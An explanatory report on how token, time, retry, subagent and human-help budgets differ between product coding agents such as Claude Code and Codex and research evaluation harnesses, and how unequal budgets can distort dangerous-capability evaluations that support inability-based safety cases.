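# Equalizing inference budgets between product agents and evaluation harnesses

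## Agents, harnesses and budgets

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it work on software. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line and a file editor, carries out the model's tool calls, and returns the results. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used examples. Researchers test models in much the same way, sometimes for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks, but often use their own programs. The agent may get more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), time or attempts in one setting than in the other. A gap in scores may therefore come from these different limits rather than from one program being better than the other.

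### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex. Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a failing test. Codex builds a prompt from its standing instructions, its tool definitions, a note on the machine and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool, such as a command that runs the test. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. With the error message in the prompt, the model can request the relevant file, then an edit, then the test again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when some limit stops it. A step is one call to the model and the actions that follow from it. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the stop.

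The model is the trained network, which turns text into more text. A product agent is the model plus the program that runs it, as sold to users or given to a company's own staff. An evaluation harness is the program an evaluator uses to run a model on test tasks; many papers call it a "scaffold". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses narrower terms: the "agent harness" drives the model, and the "evaluation harness" hands out tasks and grades the results. Either part can limit a run. The line between product and harness can also shift, since an evaluator can run Claude Code inside a test system and impose limits that no customer would face.

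Harnesses differ in how much they do before each action. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, describes two harnesses that METR uses for most of its measurements. ReAct takes one action, looks at the result and repeats. Before every action, Triframe makes one model call for strategic advice, several in parallel to propose actions, and several more to rate the proposals. Codex is close to ReAct, while Claude Code has a simple main loop that can start helpers when needed. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and finds that 11 combine several basic loop patterns, such as repeated attempts and tree search.

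One reason evaluators build their own harnesses is reproducibility. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, avoids product harnesses because their tools and retry policies differ between products and change between releases, so nobody can reproduce a score after the next update. However, evaluators then can't be sure that the model performs as well in their harness as it does in the product.

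### Why a product agent sets a floor

The doubt matters most when a test supports a safety argument. Developers can defend the release of a model with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which claims that the model cannot do the dangerous thing even with every safeguard removed. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes the usual steps. A red team, which plays the attacker, lists ways the model could cause serious harm, then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to manage before it could carry out any of those plans. If the model fails the proxy tasks even after further training on them, the developer concludes that it cannot carry out the plans. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments and that later ones would need other arguments, because models would eventually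 cross the capability thresholds.

The weak point is the inference that a model cannot do a task because it failed in an evaluation. This holds only if the evaluator did enough elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, including tools, prompts and budget. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) let the required effort depend on the attacker, so a claim about unskilled criminals needs less elicitation than a claim about a state. For the most demanding claims, they say evaluators should ideally continue until no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. They also advise evaluators to watch leaderboards and developer forums for enhancements that people already apply to similar deployed models.

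A publicly sold agent is about as well known as an approach can be, and anyone with an account can try it on the real counterpart of a proxy task and keep paying for more work. If that agent would succeed where the evaluation harness failed, the failure shows little about the risk. The test should therefore use a program at least as capable as the product and a budget at least as large. This applies to general-purpose agents as well as specialised attack tools. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) notes that general coding agents such as Codex already inspect web targets, write code, run commands and revise, which covers much of the practical work of exploiting a website.

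The product's result is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because a well-funded attacker may build a better agent or pay for many more attempts. The product is also not always the strongest option in an unattended test. METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check in on the work, whereas no one does so during its tests. The evaluator needs whichever set-up gets more out of the model. Success on a small budget is enough to disprove a claim that the model can't do a task, but failure does not prove the claim.

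### The parts of the budget

An agent's inference budget is everything it may spend on a task. A cap is the limit at which the harness stops a run, and it can be much higher than what the agent actually spends.

Tokens are the most common budget unit. In each call, the model reads input tokens and writes output tokens, which include any reasoning it does before answering. Input and output tokens have separate prices, and the cost of a run is the number of each multiplied by its price, so a dollar limit buys fewer tokens from a more expensive model. Developers who build on Claude Code's loop can set a dollar limit, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

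Wall-clock time is the time that passes between start and stop, so it depends on how busy the provider's servers are and how long the agent's own commands take. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), therefore also measures working time, which UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* defines as wall-clock time minus time spent waiting, for instance before retrying a request that the provider rejected. The example in UK AISI's *Setting Limits* allows ten minutes of working time, with thirty minutes of wall-clock time as a backstop. Working time can still be too low, because work that a helper does in parallel during a wait isn't counted.

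Harnesses with the same step limit can make different numbers of model calls. One Triframe action takes several model calls, while a ReAct action takes one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) set a common step cap for three harnesses, but the cap counted only the main conversation and not calls by helpers.

When a harness "retries", it may be resending a request that timed out, which fixes a technical fault but gives the model no second chance at the task, or it may be letting the agent attempt the task again. Best-of-n is a planned version of the second kind, in which the agent makes n attempts and a selector, such as a set of tests or another model, picks one to submit. The related measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not a selector could identify it. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, pass@10 is about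 65%. Best-of-10 reaches that figure only if the selector always picks a correct attempt when there is one.

The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can handle in a single call. Long runs fill it. Context compaction replaces the earlier part of the run with a shorter version, usually a summary, so that the run can continue. Codex does this automatically once the history passes a threshold, whereas mini-SWE-agent, a minimal research harness, does not compact and stops when the window overflows. As *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) explains, a compaction threshold affects the size of the largest prompt but does not cap the total tokens used over the run.

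A subagent is a separate model session that the main agent starts for part of the work, such as searching a large codebase. It has its own context, so it can read a lot without filling the main agent's context window. Its tokens still cost money. Several subagents running in parallel can do hours of work in a fraction of the time.

### Why token limits do not compare

Because the harness sends the whole history again with every call, input piles up much faster than new text does. Take a run of 100 calls in which the first sends 10,000 tokens and each later one sends 1,000 more than the one before. The last call sends 109,000 tokens. The run as a whole has sent 5.95 million, however little the model wrote. In general, n calls with a starting prompt of s tokens and growth of g tokens per call send

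n × s + g × n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls.

If the starting prompt is 27,000 tokens and everything else is unchanged, the extra 17,000 tokens are sent a hundred times and the total rises to 7.65 million. Liu and Han found differences of about this size, with starting prompts of 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source product OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The growth rate in the example is also realistic, if a little low. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions of everyday work with Claude Code and Codex, and found that a growing step added 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average. However, a short starting prompt does not guarantee a small total. With one model in Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

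Providers charge less for most of this input. Their servers cache the processed form of a prompt for a while and reuse it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. Zhu and colleagues put the discount at roughly tenfold. Their records contain 54.9 billion input tokens, of which 52.6 billion came from the cache, and 187 million output tokens. Even at the discount, the cached tokens made up 59.5% of the estimated cost. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports a case from Claude Code with even more input relative to output: 15.31 billion input tokens, 99.3% of them from the cache, and 20.2 million output tokens.

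Three ways of counting give very different totals for the 100-call run, assuming that every repeated token comes from the cache:

| What the limit counts | Start of 10,000 tokens | Start of 27,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All input tokens | 5,950,000 | 7,650,000 |
| Only input not read from the cache | 109,000 | 126,000 |
| Input cost in full-price tokens, cached reads at one-tenth | 693,100 | 878,400 |

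A cap of one million tokens on all input would stop the short-prompt agent at its 37th call and the long-prompt agent at its 26th, while the same cap on uncached input would stop neither. Capping cost instead does not resolve the difference, because the discount for cached input varies by vendor. Liu and Han found one vendor charging 0.287 of the full price for cached input and another charging 0.033. The short-prompt run would cost the same as 1.79 million full-price tokens at the first rate and 0.30 million at the second.

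Token counts in the logs are also easy to misread. The basic input count in Claude's logs leaves out cached tokens, while the total in Codex's includes them, so Zhu and colleagues had to convert the two products' records before comparing them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents that repair bugs, reports 91,800 input tokens per bug for Codex and 115 times fewer, or about 800, for Claude Code. The second figure almost certainly omits cached input, because it is a twentieth of the size of the starting prompt that Liu and Han later measured in Claude Code.

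Logs can omit some of an agent's usage. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on long-running conversations, found that its records left out Claude's compaction calls, a shortfall of about 4.5% in the case it checked. Token counts are also hard to compare between model families. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI split text into tokens differently, so the same prompt has a different token count for each. This problem does not arise when the same model runs in both harnesses.

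### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR's March 2024 elicitation guidelines contain an early statement of the budget problem. The score is meant to reflect what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, not just how it performed during the evaluation. The evaluator first fixes what can be fixed using a development set of tasks, then runs a separate test set and sorts the remaining failures.

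Spurious failures have little to do with ability and have an easy fix that works across tasks, such as a bug fix or a line in the prompt. The evaluator must fix them and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as a model misunderstanding a technical concept, have no obvious fix. They count as failures if the evaluator has made an honest effort to address them on the development set. Tradeoffs are failures with an easy fix for the current task that might hurt performance on others. The evaluator may either fix them during the test, or work on them beforehand and count any that remain as failures.

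Budget problems appear under all three headings. Wrong token or time limits that end a run too early count as spurious and are listed among the infrastructure bugs. Submitting unchecked work with plenty of tokens left is also spurious. Checking every step so carefully that the agent runs out of tokens is a tradeoff. Misjudging how many tokens different approaches will need, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, is a real failure.

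METR called the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation that followed them. They include no rule for deciding whether a limit that an evaluator chose on purpose was too low, though a limit entered by mistake is plainly a bug. METR does ask for the "best available scaffolding" and expects developers to have better agents than its own, including ones that use more computation per action. More recently, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR uses a development set to choose among ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and other agents. It then runs each test task six times up to a token and time limit, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

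## How unequal budgets can mislead a comparison

An agent's score depends on its budget. The same agent might solve 20 of 100 tasks with one million tokens per task and 60 with sixteen million. To compare two agents fairly, an evaluator has to know how each agent's score changes as the budget grows.

### The cumulative success curve

The cumulative success curve gives the share of tasks solved by the time a given number of tokens has been spent. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, build it from individual runs. Let sᵢ be the best score that run i reaches, which is 1 or 0 on a pass-or-fail task and can lie in between where the task gives partial credit. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. At t tokens, the run counts as

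Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (1/N) × (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)).

In a hypothetical set of four runs, each capped at 4 million tokens, one succeeds at 0.5 million and another at 3 million. A third ends at 2 million with a wrong answer, and the fourth is unfinished when it reaches the cap. The curve is at zero up to 0.5 million tokens, 25% from there to 3 million, and 50% from 3 million to the cap. There are no data beyond the cap. The curve can't fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

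The method is older than language models. In *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, first presented in 1998, Hoos and Stützle (2013) applied it to search programs that make random choices. They ran a program n times with a very high cutoff and recorded how many steps each successful run took. Then, for each number of steps, they calculated the fraction of the n runs that had succeeded by that point.

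One set of long runs is enough to draw the whole curve. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) uses such runs to simulate smaller token limits, counting a task as solved only if the original run solved it within the simulated limit. This can slightly understate scores at small budgets, since an agent told it has one million tokens may work differently from one that is a million tokens into a sixteen-million-token run. In METR's tests of Claude Code and Codex, for example, the agent received messages stating how many tokens it had left, and METR considered the possibility that an agent running short might "panic" and submit much of its work right at the end.

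### What a capped run shows

When a run reaches its cap, the evaluator learns only that the agent had not succeeded by then. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The usual example is a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends, since the doctors know only that the patient survived at least that long. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) likewise treats the cap as a lower bound on the time a stopped program needed. An agent, though, might never succeed, however much time it had. If an agent submits a wrong answer and stops before the cap, the run is an ordinary failure rather than a censored one.

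The success curve scores both as 0. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) call this treatment of stopped runs a pessimistic approximation because it sets their chance of eventual success to zero. In a safety test, underestimating the agent's chance of success means underestimating the risk.

Runs that hit a budget cap can make up a large share of the failures. In *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that reverse-engineer software, half of the 852 failed runs ended because the budget ran out. Those runs might still have failed with a larger budget. When the study raised the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge, one Claude model solved 14% of the challenges it had failed before. Runs that stayed unsolved after such changes used up the larger budget or hit the next limit. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, resumed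 the best run on each task with 12 more hours and another $10, and the results did not improve.

The same token limit can affect two agents very differently. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* found that on Cybench, a set of security challenges, one model hit a limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures and another in 19%. Most of the first model's failures were therefore unfinished runs. A larger budget might change that model's score a good deal, but it could do little for most of the second model's failures unless the agent also worked for longer.

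A fixed token cap rules out the longest tasks first. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. The cap matters for an inability claim because a serious attack may take a skilled person days.

If runs have different token caps, a plain success rate combines results from different budgets. Suppose an evaluator caps five runs at 1 million tokens and five at 4 million. One run in each group succeeds within the first million, and two more of the long runs succeed after that. The plain success rate is 40%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Too much information* (2022) uses to analyse logic solvers, stops counting each unsolved run once it reaches its cap. After the first million tokens, 8 of the 10 runs are unsolved. Four of those continue, and 2 of the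 4 stay unsolved. The estimated success rate at 4 million tokens is 1 − (8/10 × 2/4), or 60%.

The correction relies on Raghu and colleagues' assumption that the stopping rule doesn't depend on how the run is going. This is true of a fixed budget but not of a monitor that ends runs because they look hopeless. Agents also give up, which logic solvers usually don't. If an evaluator recorded runs in which the agent gave up as censored, the estimate would be calculated as if those runs would have gone on to succeed as often as the others.

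### An example with crossing curves

In this invented example, the same model attempts each of 100 tasks once in a research harness and once in a product agent. The evaluator counts tokens the same way for both.

| Cap per task | Solved in the research harness | Solved in the product agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 30 | 20 |
| 4 million tokens | 40 | 40 |
| 16 million tokens | 42 | 60 |

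The harness solves more tasks than the product at 1 million tokens, the same number at 4 million, and 18 fewer at 16 million. This could be because the product uses its first million tokens to read the code and write a plan, which helps only on long tasks. The harness might start work at once but, like mini-SWE-agent, stop when its context window is full.

Now suppose the evaluator gives the harness 16 million tokens per task and limits the product to 1 million. The harness scores 42 and the product 20, so the harness looks twice as good. Its 22-task lead can be broken down in two ways, both correct. At 16 million tokens, the harness completes 18 fewer tasks than the product, but the product's smaller budget lowers its score by 40 (−18 + 40 = 22). At 1 million tokens, the harness completes 10 more tasks than the product, and its larger budget adds another 12 (10 + 12 = 22). Because the curves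 cross, both the size and the sign of the harness's own contribution depend on the budget used to measure it.

The mistake could reverse a safety decision. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, one piece of evidence is that the model scores no higher than a human baseline, such as a cybersecurity apprentice's score. If the baseline here were 50 tasks, the model would fall below it with 42 in the harness and exceed it with 60 in the product.

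The totals also hide which tasks each agent solved. At 16 million tokens, the harness misses at least 18 tasks that the product solves, and more if it solves some that the product does not. At 4 million, both solve 40 tasks, but these could be the same 40 or 80 different ones. In a claim about what the model cannot do, any task it solves in either program should count as one it can do.

Performance curves do cross in practice. Hoos and Stützle show two search algorithms whose curves meet at about 120 steps. The early leader levels off at a success rate of about 9%, while the other keeps rising. They write that in such a case the outcome "depends entirely on the cutoff time". *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) finds crossings between the curves for two ways of choosing among a model's sampled answers. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), Liu, Mang and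 colleagues compared coding agents with people on a programming contest problem. The agents levelled off during runs of up to three days, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook them.

### The opposite error

Suppose a second research harness has the same curve as the product, solving 20, 40 and 60 tasks at the three budgets. The evaluator can run it with only 4 million tokens per task, while the product's published score comes from runs with 16 million. The harness scores 40 and the product 60, so the harness looks 20 tasks worse only because its budget was smaller.

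A slower harness can also look deficient when the time limits are equal. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on the same command-line tasks in Codex and in Terminus-2, a research harness. Codex was about 20 percentage points ahead under the standard time limits, but most of the gap disappeared with limits up to 32 times as long. Terminus-2 mainly needed more time, which matters to a customer waiting for an answer but much less to an evaluator measuring what the model can do.

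### Why equal budgets are not enough

In the invented example, suppose the evaluator caps both agents at 1 million tokens. The comparison correctly shows that the research harness scores higher at that budget, but its score of 30 is only half of what the model achieves in the product with 16 million tokens. An evaluator who used this test to choose a harness would also pick the research harness, which levels off at 42 with larger budgets. A matched test at 4 million tokens would wrongly suggest that the two are interchangeable.

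The evaluator has to answer two separate questions. The first is whether the harness is as good as the product. To answer it, the evaluator has to test both with equal budgets, because otherwise the difference in scores includes the effect of the difference in budgets, and the tests have to cover the range of budgets that the claim is about. Hansen, Tušar and colleagues (2016) note in *COCO*, a procedure for testing optimisation software, that algorithms are comparable only up to the smallest budget given to any of them. If one agent had 4 million tokens and the other 16 million, the evaluator can compare their curves only up to 4 million.

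We also cannot tell from a comparison between two agents whether the model has had enough budget to show its ability, since both agents may have had too little. The product's curve is still rising between 4 and 16 million tokens, where it gains 20 tasks, so even its score of 60 is only a lower bound. AISI says the same of any score taken while the curve is still rising.

A flat curve can reflect the harness's limit rather than the model's. The research harness gains only 2 tasks from a fourfold increase in budget because of its own limit, but someone who had seen only that curve might conclude that the model's limit is a little above 42. McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn caps and timeouts can flatten a curve in this way, and that even a shared test set-up does not guarantee full elicitation.

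Averaging over tasks can also mislead an evaluator about when to stop. Hoos and Stützle tested a search program on 100 logic problems. On any one problem, its chance of success in the next step was roughly the same however long it had been running, so there was no best point to stop. But on the averaged curve, about 750 steps looked like the best point, because by then the program had solved most of the easy problems and the hard ones contributed little. An agent's averaged curve can flatten for the same reason. If the safety argument rests on a few hard tasks, the evaluator should look at those tasks separately.

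### What each error costs

If unequal budgets make a poor harness look adequate, the developer may accept a false inability claim in its safety case and release the model on that basis. If they make a good harness look deficient, engineers may spend weeks rebuilding a program that only needed a higher limit, or critics may dismiss a sound test. Any tasks the model solved in that test still count against an inability claim.

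A standard rule from decision theory shows how the difference in cost should affect the burden of proof. Let p be the probability that the inability claim is false, A the cost of accepting it when it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it when it is true. Accepting has the lower expected cost when p × A is less than (1 − p) × R, that is, when

p < R / (A + R).

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same threshold for approving a manufacturing capability. If a false acceptance is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the developer should accept the claim only if it has a less than 1% chance of being false. Nobody has dependable figures for A and R in this setting. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative risk threshold because they think quantitative ones can't yet be evaluated reliably. The rule still shows that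 an evaluator who treats the two errors as equally bad will accept too many inability claims.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating capability results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative safety margin. The margin helps only if it is larger than what the test missed. With a baseline of 50, the harness's score of 42 leaves a margin of 8 tasks, but the product solves 18 more tasks than the harness. The evaluator could have known that 8 was too small only by running the product on a comparable budget.

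### Equal caps and equal spending

Under the same cap, one agent may declare the task finished and stop after 3 million tokens, while another continues to 16 million. How much of the cap agents use also depends on the type of task. McFadyen and colleagues set a cap of 10 million tokens on both a mathematics benchmark and a set of command-line tasks. When the agents received no feedback on their answers, 5.8% of the mathematics runs and 34.5% of the command-line runs used up the budget. The other runs ended when a separate model flagged the agent as repeating itself.

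An equal budget cap is usually the right match when comparing a harness with a product. Hansen and colleagues count the stopping rule as part of the algorithm, and stopping too soon is a defect that forcing the program to continue would hide.

An inability claim is different, because an attacker whose agent stops early can tell it to continue, so the evaluator needs to know what happens when the unsolved runs use the whole budget. Liu and colleagues resumed each session that stopped early from where it had ended until it reached 100 million tokens. Their tasks had continuous scores and no known best solution, so there was always something left to improve. On pass-or-fail tasks, using more tokens after a task is solved adds nothing, so an evaluator would want to resume only the failures. But an agent that can infer this rule learns from being resumed that its answer was wrong. That hint is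 realistic if the attacker could see that an exploit had failed, but it gives the agent too much help if the attacker couldn't tell.

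## What coding products and research harnesses let an agent spend

Claude Code and Codex put few limits on what an agent may spend on a single task. Most of their limits apply to a customer's total use, a single command or a failed request. In a research harness, the evaluator usually sets each run's budget in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI often change their products' settings, so a default is reliable only for the version or date it comes from.

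### Plan, spending and turn limits

Claude subscribers have a usage allowance for each session and each week. The main agent and all its subagents draw on the same allowances, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* as of October 2026. OpenAI's allowance for Codex depends on the plan. In June 2026, the Pro plan included 5 or 20 times as much Codex use as the cheaper Plus plan, according to OpenAI's *Codex manual*. Customers can also use Codex with an API key and pay per token.

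None of these limits caps a single run. A subscriber can use a week's allowance on one bug or spread it over a hundred, and one who runs out mid-task can continue the following week.

Claude Code also has optional limits on turns and dollars spent. They work only in print mode, where the user passes a prompt on the command line and the program runs without a conversation. According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, in June 2026 there was no turn limit by default, and a run that reached a user-set turn limit ended with an error.

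Codex is getting a token budget for a whole session. OpenAI's sample configuration file from September 2026, *示例配置*, lists it as under development and off by default. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, says it first appeared in an August test release, version 0.150.0-alpha. With the budget on, Codex adds up the tokens used by all the agents in the session, reminds them of the budget at intervals and aborts the work when the tokens run out. Vaughan notes that previously a main agent and its eight subagents each used tokens separately, with no shared limit.

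Codex also lets the user set how the budget counts tokens, with one weight for tokens the model writes and another for input it processes. Both weights are 1.0 by default, so a session that processes 500,000 tokens of input and writes 50,000 uses 550,000 tokens of the budget. If the user lowers the input weight to 0.1, the same session uses 100,000.

### Timeouts and retries

Claude Code sets a default time limit for each command, and the model can ask for more time up to a maximum. *Claude Code environment variables*, a third-party guide from June 2026, lists the default as two minutes and the maximum as ten. Users can change these settings, and an example in Anthropic's *Environment variables* (September 2026) raises the default to five minutes. In Codex, the agent can wait up to five minutes at a time for new output from a background command. These limits matter for security tasks because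 an agent that has to compile a large program or search through many passwords may run out of command time with most of its tokens unused.

Claude Code resends a request up to ten times, with increasingly long waits, if it fails for a temporary reason such as an overloaded server. By default, a request times out after ten minutes. Anthropic lists both figures in its error reference of November 2026. For Codex, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* (June 2026) gives four retries for a failed request and five for a response that breaks off. In the September file, users can raise either number to 100.

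The number of retries affects how often a network fault ends a run. If one request in a thousand meets an outage that outlasts all the retries, a run of 50 requests has a 5% chance of hitting such an outage, and a run of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A low retry count is therefore most likely to end long runs, which matter most for a claim that an agent can't do a task.

Claude Code also lets the model recover from some mistakes. If the model's output announces a tool call but omits it, Claude Code prompts the model for the call up to twice before ending the turn, compared with only once before version 2.1.307. A research harness that stops at the first malformed call gives the same model fewer chances to recover.

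### Context and reasoning effort

In June 2026, Claude Code automatically compacted a conversation when it filled about 95% of the context window, according to *Environment variables*, an earlier copy of Anthropic's settings page. Codex uses each model's default threshold unless the user sets another. OpenAI's sample file sets the threshold at 64,000 tokens for a 128,000-token window, which would trigger compaction when the window is half full.

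Both products also shorten long tool output. Codex's sample configuration file limits each stored result to 12,000 tokens, and Claude Code removes the middle of any command output above a set length. This reduces total input on long runs, but the agent may miss a line it needs.

Reasoning effort is also a budget setting, because it affects how much the model writes before each action. Codex has five levels, from minimal to extra high, and the sample file uses medium. Running Codex at medium effort, even with a very large token cap, does not test what a customer gets at the highest level.

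### Subagents and parallel work

In June 2026, Codex by default allowed six open agent threads at a time and did not let subagents start their own subagents. OpenAI advised users to keep the limit on nesting because deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated delegation, which uses more tokens and takes longer. By September, OpenAI had renamed the setting for the number of threads, and Codex chose the default itself.

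The limit caps how many subagents can run at once, not their total work. For example, Codex can start a worker for each row of a spreadsheet and give each one 30 minutes. With 60 rows and six workers at a time, that allows 30 hours of agent work in five hours.

Codex normally starts subagents when the user asks for them or the project's instructions call for delegation. In September 2026, OpenAI also offered an Ultra setting for some accounts and models. With this setting, the agent delegates suitable work without being asked.

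In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the model writes a script that runs dozens to hundreds of subagents. The limits in June 2026 were 1,000 subagents per run and 16 at a time, according to zby's *Ingest*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation. The script can have several agents draft a plan from different angles and then compare the drafts, or have agents try to refute each other's findings. It can also repeat a repair until a check passes or two rounds bring no progress. The user sees one task, but it may include many attempts and a step that selects among them.

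A customer can start a workflow by including the word "ultracode" in a request. Since version 2.1.210, the word has had no effect in prompts passed to print mode, a natural choice for automated evaluations. The same request could therefore give a customer hundreds of subagents but an evaluator only a single agent. The evaluator can avoid this difference by turning on the ultracode setting at launch and allowing the program to start workflows.

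### Limits in research harnesses

In its February 2026 comparison, METR budgeted 8 million tokens per run for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, whichever harness the model ran in. METR runs these tests on Inspect, where the evaluator chooses the limits. Terminus-2, the default agent of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, has a time limit for each task.

| Allowance | Claude Code (June to November 2026) | Codex (June to September 2026) | Research harnesses |
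|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Session and weekly plan limits; optional dollar cap in print mode | Plan limits; optional token budget, in development and off by default | ReAct and Triframe: 8 or 16 million tokens per run, depending on the model |
| Turns | No limit by default; optional cap in print mode | Not stated | ReAct and Triframe: not stated |
| Time for one command | 2 minutes by default, 10 at most | 5 minutes for each wait on a background command | ReAct and Triframe: not stated |
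| Time for a whole run | Not stated | 30 minutes for each worker in a batch job | Inspect: set by the evaluator; Terminus-2: a limit for each task |
| Retries of a failed request | Up to 10 | 4, or 5 for a broken-off response | ReAct and Triframe: not stated |
| Compaction | At about 95% of the window | Threshold depends on the model | Mini-SWE-agent: none; ReAct and Triframe: not stated |
| Parallel help | Up to 1,000 subagents in a workflow, 16 at a time | 6 agent threads at a time in June, one level deep | ReAct: none; Triframe: several proposals and ratings before each action |
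| Human help | Permissions, answers and restarts | Permissions, answers and restarts | None in METR's runs |

Actual use can be far lower than these allowances. The Belgian research institute imec ran 64 coding tasks in Claude Code, Codex and a third coding agent, Pi, using two open-weight models and each program's default settings. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* reports a limit of four hours per run, but the total agent times work out to an average of 6 to 16 minutes per task, so a two-hour limit would have made no difference to a typical task. A few agents in Pi reached the four-hour limit after getting stuck in a loop and writing gibberish, and imec corrected its averages for them.

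Token use was closer to the limits that evaluators set. In imec's test, agents averaged 3 to 7.5 million input tokens and 33,000 to 62,000 output tokens per task. An 8-million-token budget is only slightly above the highest of these averages if the harness counts all the input each time the agent sends it, but more than a hundred times what the agents used if it counts only output. The models and tasks differ from METR's, so the figures don't show that METR's budget was too small.

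### The missing user

Users of Claude Code or Codex contribute to the result in ways that token counts don't measure. By default, Codex lets the agent read files but not change them, and the agent can ask the user for permission to do more. OpenAI's reference recommends turning these requests off for unattended runs. An evaluator who kept the defaults could end up testing an agent that needs permission to edit a file, with no user there to grant it.

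The user also deals with errors. For several errors that persist after Claude Code runs out of retries, Anthropic advises sending the message again or typing "try again". This takes the user a few seconds, and the agent continues with its history intact. In an unattended run, the same error may end the attempt. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, that would count as a spurious failure to be fixed and rerun, but an evaluator has to notice it first. When METR tested the two products itself, it added retries for requests that timed out.

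A user can also correct the agent's course. If an agent misreads a bug report, repairs the wrong function and reports that it has finished, a user who notices can tell it in one sentence, perhaps 20 tokens of input, that its answer was wrong and where to look. The agent might not have learned this from a million more tokens of unaided work.

OpenAI's records suggest that its researchers often step in to help agents. In August 2026 agents still needed human intervention on more than half the jobs that would take a person four to eight hours, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. By October agents were completing an estimated 35% of such jobs on their own, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. So when a researcher completes a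 long job with Codex, the result often depends partly on the researcher's help.

Models may also behave as if a user were there. METR found that GPT-5 ended many of its runs in Codex with a short report and an offer of further work, such as committing the changes, although the test was fully automated. METR suspects the model is in an unfamiliar situation when there is no user. It also thinks telling the agents not to give up early could moderately improve their results.

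Vendors are automating some of what the user does. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* (November 2026), a Claude Code user can set a goal, and the agent works until it meets the goal, a model judges the goal impossible, or an error needs a person's attention. Codex users can have a subagent review permission requests. Evaluators can use the same features to keep an agent working, but these features can't supply what an experienced user knows about the problem.

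How much this matters depends on which risk the inability claim is meant to rule out. An unattended run is the right test if the worry is an agent acting alone. But a person misusing the model will probably answer its questions and restart it, as customers do, and a skilled attacker may give it better directions than most customers could.

### What heavy users spend

According to figures OpenAI published, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent tokens a day in October 2026, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. These amounts are based on API list prices, which are what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens, not what the computing cost OpenAI.

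These researchers' spending is growing fast. OpenAI (2026) reported a median of more than $600 a day for mid-August and a 90th percentile of more than $7,000. The September figures were $1,500 and $11,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. An evaluation budget matched to their August spending would have been out of date by October.

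Evaluations typically spend far less on each task. imec says its 64 tasks cost about $98 at Anthropic's API prices, or $1.53 each. *Reveree*, the study of agents that reverse-engineer software, allowed $3 to $5 per challenge. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use costs as much as about 1,600 of imec's tasks, and daily use at the 90th percentile costs as much as about 15,000.

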